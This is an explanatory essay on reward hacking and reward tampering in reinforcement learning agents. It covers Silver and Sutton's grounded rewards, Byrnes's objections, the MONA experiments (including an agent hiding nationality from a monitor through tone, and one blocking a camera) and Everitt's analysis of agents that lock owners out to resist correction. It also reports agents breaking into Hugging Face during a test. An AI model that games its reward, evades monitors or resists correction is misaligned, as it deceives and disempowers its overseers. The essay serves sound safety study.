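### Checking scores against real outcomes

Real outcomes can reveal errors that all the critics share. WM-PPO, for example, gives weight to its predicted comparisons only when similar ones have proved right in the game. Developers can retrain a reward model on new human judgements of the responses it currently scores highest.

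*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that retraining reduces over-optimisation from round to round, but that the improvement levels off after about three rounds. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that, for an 8-billion-parameter model, new judgements corrected the reward model each time, but the policy over-optimised against each corrected version within 200 training steps. KataGo's repairs also each worked only until an adversary trained against them.

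These checks work best when mistakes are common and do little harm. The robot can learn from a few spilled glasses that carrying them quickly is riskier than its critic predicted. But if the robot has never tried anything like a high-scoring plan, the only direct test may be to carry it out, which could cause damage that can't be undone.

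## Where would a general agent's reward come from, and could the agent interfere with it?

Real outcomes can correct a critic only if something turns them into a reward. In Go, the rules do this. The household robot's designers set a reward of 10 for a delivery, but a camera, a person or a program still has to check that the delivery took place. An agent that people can ask for anything, from Spanish lessons to a new drug, would need something to judge the outcome of every task, and it might find ways to influence that judgment.

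### Four sources of reward

The table compares four sources of reward for an agent that teaches someone Spanish.

| Source | Example | How the reward could rise without better teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable result | Score on an automatically marked test | The agent drills the student on the test's questions |
| Human rating | A teacher's opinion of each lesson plan | The agent writes plans that look impressive |
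| Measurement of the world | Hours of Spanish that a microphone picks up | The agent leaves the radio on |
| Reward network adjusted by the user | A mixture of exam results and practice time, which changes when the student complains | The agent talks the student out of complaining |

Checkable results are the most reliable source of reward where they exist. In formal mathematics, a program accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a longer search finds more real proofs. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with such a program. But a proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving, software tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and much open-ended work has no checker.

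Human ratings can cover almost any task, but people reward only what they recognise as good, and an answer can please them without being true. Replacing the raters with a reward model reduces the human labour needed, but a search for high-reward actions can then exploit the model's errors as well as the raters'.

Choosing a reward that matches what people want is hard even without such errors. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want.

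### The case for measuring consequences

David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, including temporal-difference learning. They argue that human ratings limit what an agent can learn. An expert usually rates a lesson plan before any student has tried it, so the agent can't discover a way of teaching that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton want the reward to depend on what happens afterwards, and they call this a grounded reward.

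Silver and Sutton still let a person's opinion count as reward, as long as the person judges an action after its consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, whereas an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess.

Many signals in the world could serve as a reward, such as exam results, heart rate, profit, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. Pursuing one of them might require many skills, but it wouldn't make the agent do whatever its user asks. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest making the reward function a neural network. It would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input, and select or combine signals to suit the user's goal. The network would then learn from how satisfied the user is.

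Suppose a user asks an agent to improve their fitness, and the network first gives 1 point per thousand steps and 1 point per hour of sleep. A day with 8,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep earns 15 points. A day with 14,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep earns 19, so the agent pushes the user to walk more and sleep less. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network raises the weight on sleep to 4. The day with more sleep now earns 36 points and the other earns 34, so the agent changes its advice, which shows that a single complaint can redirect a great deal of learning.

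Silver and Sutton see this as a safety advantage. If an agent assigned to make paperclips began to cause distress, the network could change the reward long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with the way people set goals for each other and revise those goals when someone exploits them. They also expect real-world trials, such as those for a new drug, to slow any AI that tries to improve itself.

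They acknowledge that the plan offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that agents acting on their own for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn mostly from experience. But he argues that nobody knows how to choose a safe reward for it, and he supports this by looking for ways to game each reward they propose.

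If the reward depends on steps counted by a wearable tracker, an agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes sleep, the agent could drug the user. An agent with five years to raise someone's Spanish exam results could copy itself to earn or steal money, then bribe the examiner with it. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could force the user to report satisfaction.

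Adjusting the network's weights doesn't remove these options. In the fitness example, suppose the paint shaker records 100,000 steps while the user sleeps for 7 hours. With the corrected weights, that day earns 128 instead of 36. Lowering the weight on steps reduces the advantage, but using the shaker still earns more at any weight above zero, and at zero the agent has no reason to encourage walking. The network can't distinguish real steps from false ones when both reach it as the same number.

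Byrnes pictures a system that picks weights for a hundred different signals, though he acknowledges that this is his reading of a vague description. He objects that a clever way of choosing the weights doesn't help if every possible combination is dangerous. The network that Silver and Sutton describe could take in much more than a hundred numbers, including conversations with the user, and might notice that the user hadn't left the sofa. But the agent could try to manipulate any input that helps the network detect cheating.

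Byrnes adds in *Foom & Doom 2* that designers write reward functions in code, not natural language, so they can't just tell the agent to support human well-being. A designer could put a language model or another learning system inside the reward function to interpret that instruction, but Byrnes expects that agents would still game the reward in different ways.

Developers deal with reward hacking by watching an agent, switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as one more obstacle. Such an agent might behave well while they are watching and copy itself to another computer before they notice anything wrong.

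He also warns against trusting such an agent just because it seems friendly. An agent that learned almost everything by maximising measurements would have neither people's innate social drives nor a language model's tendency to imitate people, so its designers would have to find a reward that made it kind.

### Does correction keep up with the agent?

Sutton and Byrnes exchanged replies about the post on X in April 2025. That September, Sutton told a conference that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI and benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Even if he is right about their motives, his claim doesn't provide a reward function that would withstand Byrnes's examples.

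Silver and Sutton's paper already contains a stronger defence, which requires only that people can correct the reward faster than the agent can exploit it. Byrnes's examples show that none of the proposed rewards is safe to maximise without limit, but this defence doesn't need one that is. Whether people can correct the reward in time depends on how soon they notice a problem and whether the agent lets them fix it. They would notice the paint shaker within a day, but not a bribe that the agent plans to pay in five years.

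A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway, because an agent that cheats isn't very useful. Byrnes partly agrees, and he expected AI companies to correct the dishonesty of early-2025 language models, since they can penalise a flagrant lie as easily as a wrong answer. But companies can't penalise cheating that nobody detects.

Byrnes's examples also assume that the agent pursues its reward, which Turner disputes. If training gives the agent other goals, it might have no interest in the paint shaker. Byrnes replies that things would turn out well only if these goals cancelled out the mistakes in the reward, and that there is little reason to expect this. That is a fair reply to anyone relying on luck, but his evidence shows only that the designers lack a good argument for safety. It doesn't justify his near-certainty that an agent of this kind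 that seemed friendly would be pretending.

Giving the agent only short-term goals would remove much of its motive for elaborate cheating. An agent that has to improve someone's fitness within the next hour gains little from a five-year plan to cheat. But it also can't guide someone through a five-year Spanish course unless someone else does the long-term planning.

### Approval in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer supply it. (MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.) The overseer judges whether each step looks useful for the future, and the agent learns from that judgement instead of from the step's later results. Training favours actions that lead to a high value of

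ordinary training: r + γ·V(s′)

MONA: r + approval

The overseer's approval replaces V(s′), the critic's forecast for the next state. An agent can still learn to prepare for distant goals, but only by taking steps that the overseer can see are useful.

Suppose a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 1 point for correct tests and up to 1 point for the share of them that its program passes. If the tests are thorough, it earns 1 point for the tests and 0.6 for the program. If they are correct but trivial, it earns 1 point for each. Ordinary training without discounting credits the trivial tests with 2 points and the thorough tests with 1.6, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both kinds of test with 1 point, so the easier program that follows gives the model no reason to prefer trivial tests.

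In this example the overseer doesn't notice that the tests are trivial. MONA still removes the incentive to write them, because it doesn't pass the later reward back to the earlier step.

### Three experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues ran the programming experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not how much they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward during training but did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent earned less during training but did better on those tests. These results came from ten training runs with each method.

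The setting was somewhat artificial because Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They caution that this may have affected what it explored and learned.

The second experiment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

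With ordinary training, the agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in its tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance didn't change, and its score was about as high as possible without using nationality.

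In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the agent still hid it. They think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, which shaped what it tried during training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden messages, but not that the monitor's penalty caused them.

The third experiment used a small simulated grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 for every move. The run ended when the camera saw a box go in. Pushing in one box, as intended, would earn 0.90 if it took 10 moves. Blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole would earn 1.80 if it took 20 moves. Agents that learned from rewards many moves ahead blocked the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and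 stopped.

In the grid, the researchers also varied the quality of the approval by calculating it from the values of a policy that already did the task properly, then adding random errors. With larger errors, the agent had to learn from rewards several moves ahead to solve the task, but at some intermediate horizon it still performed well without blocking the camera. A designer facing a new task would have no such policy, and might not know which horizon was safe.

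### When approval depends on results

Letting the overseer see what each step led to can make approval worse. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision from the rewritten application, and using the result as approval. The agent quickly learned to hide nationality in its tone again, because this led the frozen copy to the right answer.

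This result bears on Silver and Sutton's proposal, which has the reward reflect consequences so that the agent can find strategies people would have underrated. MONA keeps consequences out of the approval because strategies found this way can include cheating. For example, a better way to teach Spanish and a way to bribe the examiner could both earn a high grounded reward, and an overseer might have approved neither in advance.

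Using better forecasters as overseers doesn't fully avoid the problem. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how well each loan application will turn out. Traders might spot the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hidden message without understanding it.

### What the method costs

MONA limits an agent to plans that make sense to the overseer, which excludes harmful plans but also brilliant ones that the overseer doesn't understand. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, top players thought the program's 37th move was a blunder and only later understood how good it was. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA agent to learn such a move. The agent could still exceed human ability in tasks where people can recognise a good step more easily than they can think of one.

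The experiments don't measure how large this loss would be in practice. The MONA agents earned less of the reward that ordinary training maximises, almost by definition, but in the programming task this made them more useful. In Go, where the reward is exactly right, the same restriction would only make the program weaker. The researchers say that current systems probably don't need MONA and recommend better monitoring first.

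Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that general AI will probably need long-term goals, but he thinks this is bad for safety.

MONA also doesn't stop an agent from cheating within one step. The programming agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also mislead the overseer about how useful a step is, because it is still rewarded for the overseer's approval of that step. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable harm. MONA only removes an incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a language model that already tended to cheat might continue to do so.

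### Three robots that could rewrite their reward

An agent can hack its reward without changing the process that produces it. For example, a tutoring agent rewarded for test scores could drill a student on the test's questions. Reward tampering means changing the process itself, for example by blocking a camera used to compute the reward. Whether an agent has a motive to tamper depends on how it chooses its actions.

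Suppose a program on the household robot's computer uses a camera to monitor the living room and records a reward of 10 for each glass delivered. The robot can make one delivery per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot could also spend one step rewriting the program to record 100 at every later step, whatever happens in the living room.

A robot that plans to maximise future readings has a strong motive to rewrite the program that computes its reward. Delivering glasses forever gives 10 + 0.9 × 10 + … = 100, while rewriting the program gives 0 for the first step but 0 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 in total. Afterwards, it would also have a motive to stop anyone from restoring the program. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent's world model should predict reward along with other consequences. An agent that planned with those predictions would have the same motive if its model covered the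 program that computes its reward.

In a 2021 paper on reward tampering, Tom Everitt and his colleagues analysed a different design, in which the agent predicts each possible future and scores it with its current reward function. A robot of this kind predicts that if it rewrites the program, it will have no further reason to deliver anything. That future contains readings of 100 but no glasses, and the robot's current reward function scores it as 0, so the robot leaves the program alone.

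The same reasoning can make the robot resist correction. Suppose the owner wants to fix a mistake in the program so that it rewards the robot for bringing water only on request, which would mean a delivery in four steps out of ten. The present reward function counts glasses, so it scores that future at about 40 instead of 100. If the robot could prevent the change by spending one step locking the owner out of the computer, it would expect 0.9 × 100 = 90, so it would try to do that.

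Everitt and his colleagues also considered an agent that ignores how a change to its reward function would affect its later behavior. It plans as if it would keep delivering glasses, so it expects 100 whether or not the owner changes the program, and has no reason to interfere. But it predicts its own behavior wrongly, so it might start a long job that it will abandon as soon as the owner makes the change.

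A robot that acts purely on habit has no motive to tamper, because it doesn't compare futures, but it could still do so. If it accidentally rewrote its reward program during training, the high readings would strengthen whatever it had just done, much as a single press of Turner's button would. It might also have a habit of editing any program that reports an error, and apply that habit to the reward program. If its weights no longer change, an accident can't create a new habit, but the robot could still act on the habits it already has.

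### Protecting the camera and the people

Scoring the future with the present reward function protects the function but not the information it receives. If the function scores camera images, the robot could hold a photograph of a full glass in front of the lens. Its present reward function would give the photograph 10 points, the same as a real delivery.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) argues that an agent can avoid this kind of self-delusion if it scores the state of the world as represented in its own model, instead of scoring its observations. The robot would then predict that, even with the photograph, there would still be no glass in the living room. But designers would have to identify what represents a delivered glass in the robot's world model, and keep the reward attached to it as the model changes. This is the same difficulty as making an innate circuit refer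 to a learned concept.

If the reward depends on people's judgement, an agent could also interfere by changing that judgement. For example, a robot might persuade its owner to enjoy the sound of breaking glass. Hibbard proposes evaluating outcomes at one time by the views of humans at a different time. If only the owner's view before the persuasion counts, the robot gains nothing from changing it. However, that rule would also make the robot disregard an owner who had changed their mind for good reasons, unless the designers found a way to tell the two cases apart.

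### Where a planner with a critic fits

A robot that scores its plans only with a learned critic may at first have no drive to rewrite the program that computes its reward, just as someone who has never taken heroin may not crave it. But if the robot once raised its reward this way by accident, the critic would score that plan higher, and the robot could start to tamper on purpose.

A learned critic can also give an agent a different reason to change its reward. Byrnes gives the example of people with alcoholism who take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. They change what their brain will reward to match what they already value. A robot whose critic rated deliveries highly could do the same, for example by removing a new penalty for delivering at night.

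Ordinary learning can correct a critic after the agent carries out a bad plan, but Byrnes points out that this is too late for plans such as editing the reward function or copying the agent to another computer. The designers would have to know beforehand how the critic scores those plans, and whether the policy would carry them out without the critic evaluating them first.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked. This doesn't show which internal mechanism was responsible, since planning for a higher score and habits from earlier training could each produce the same behavior.
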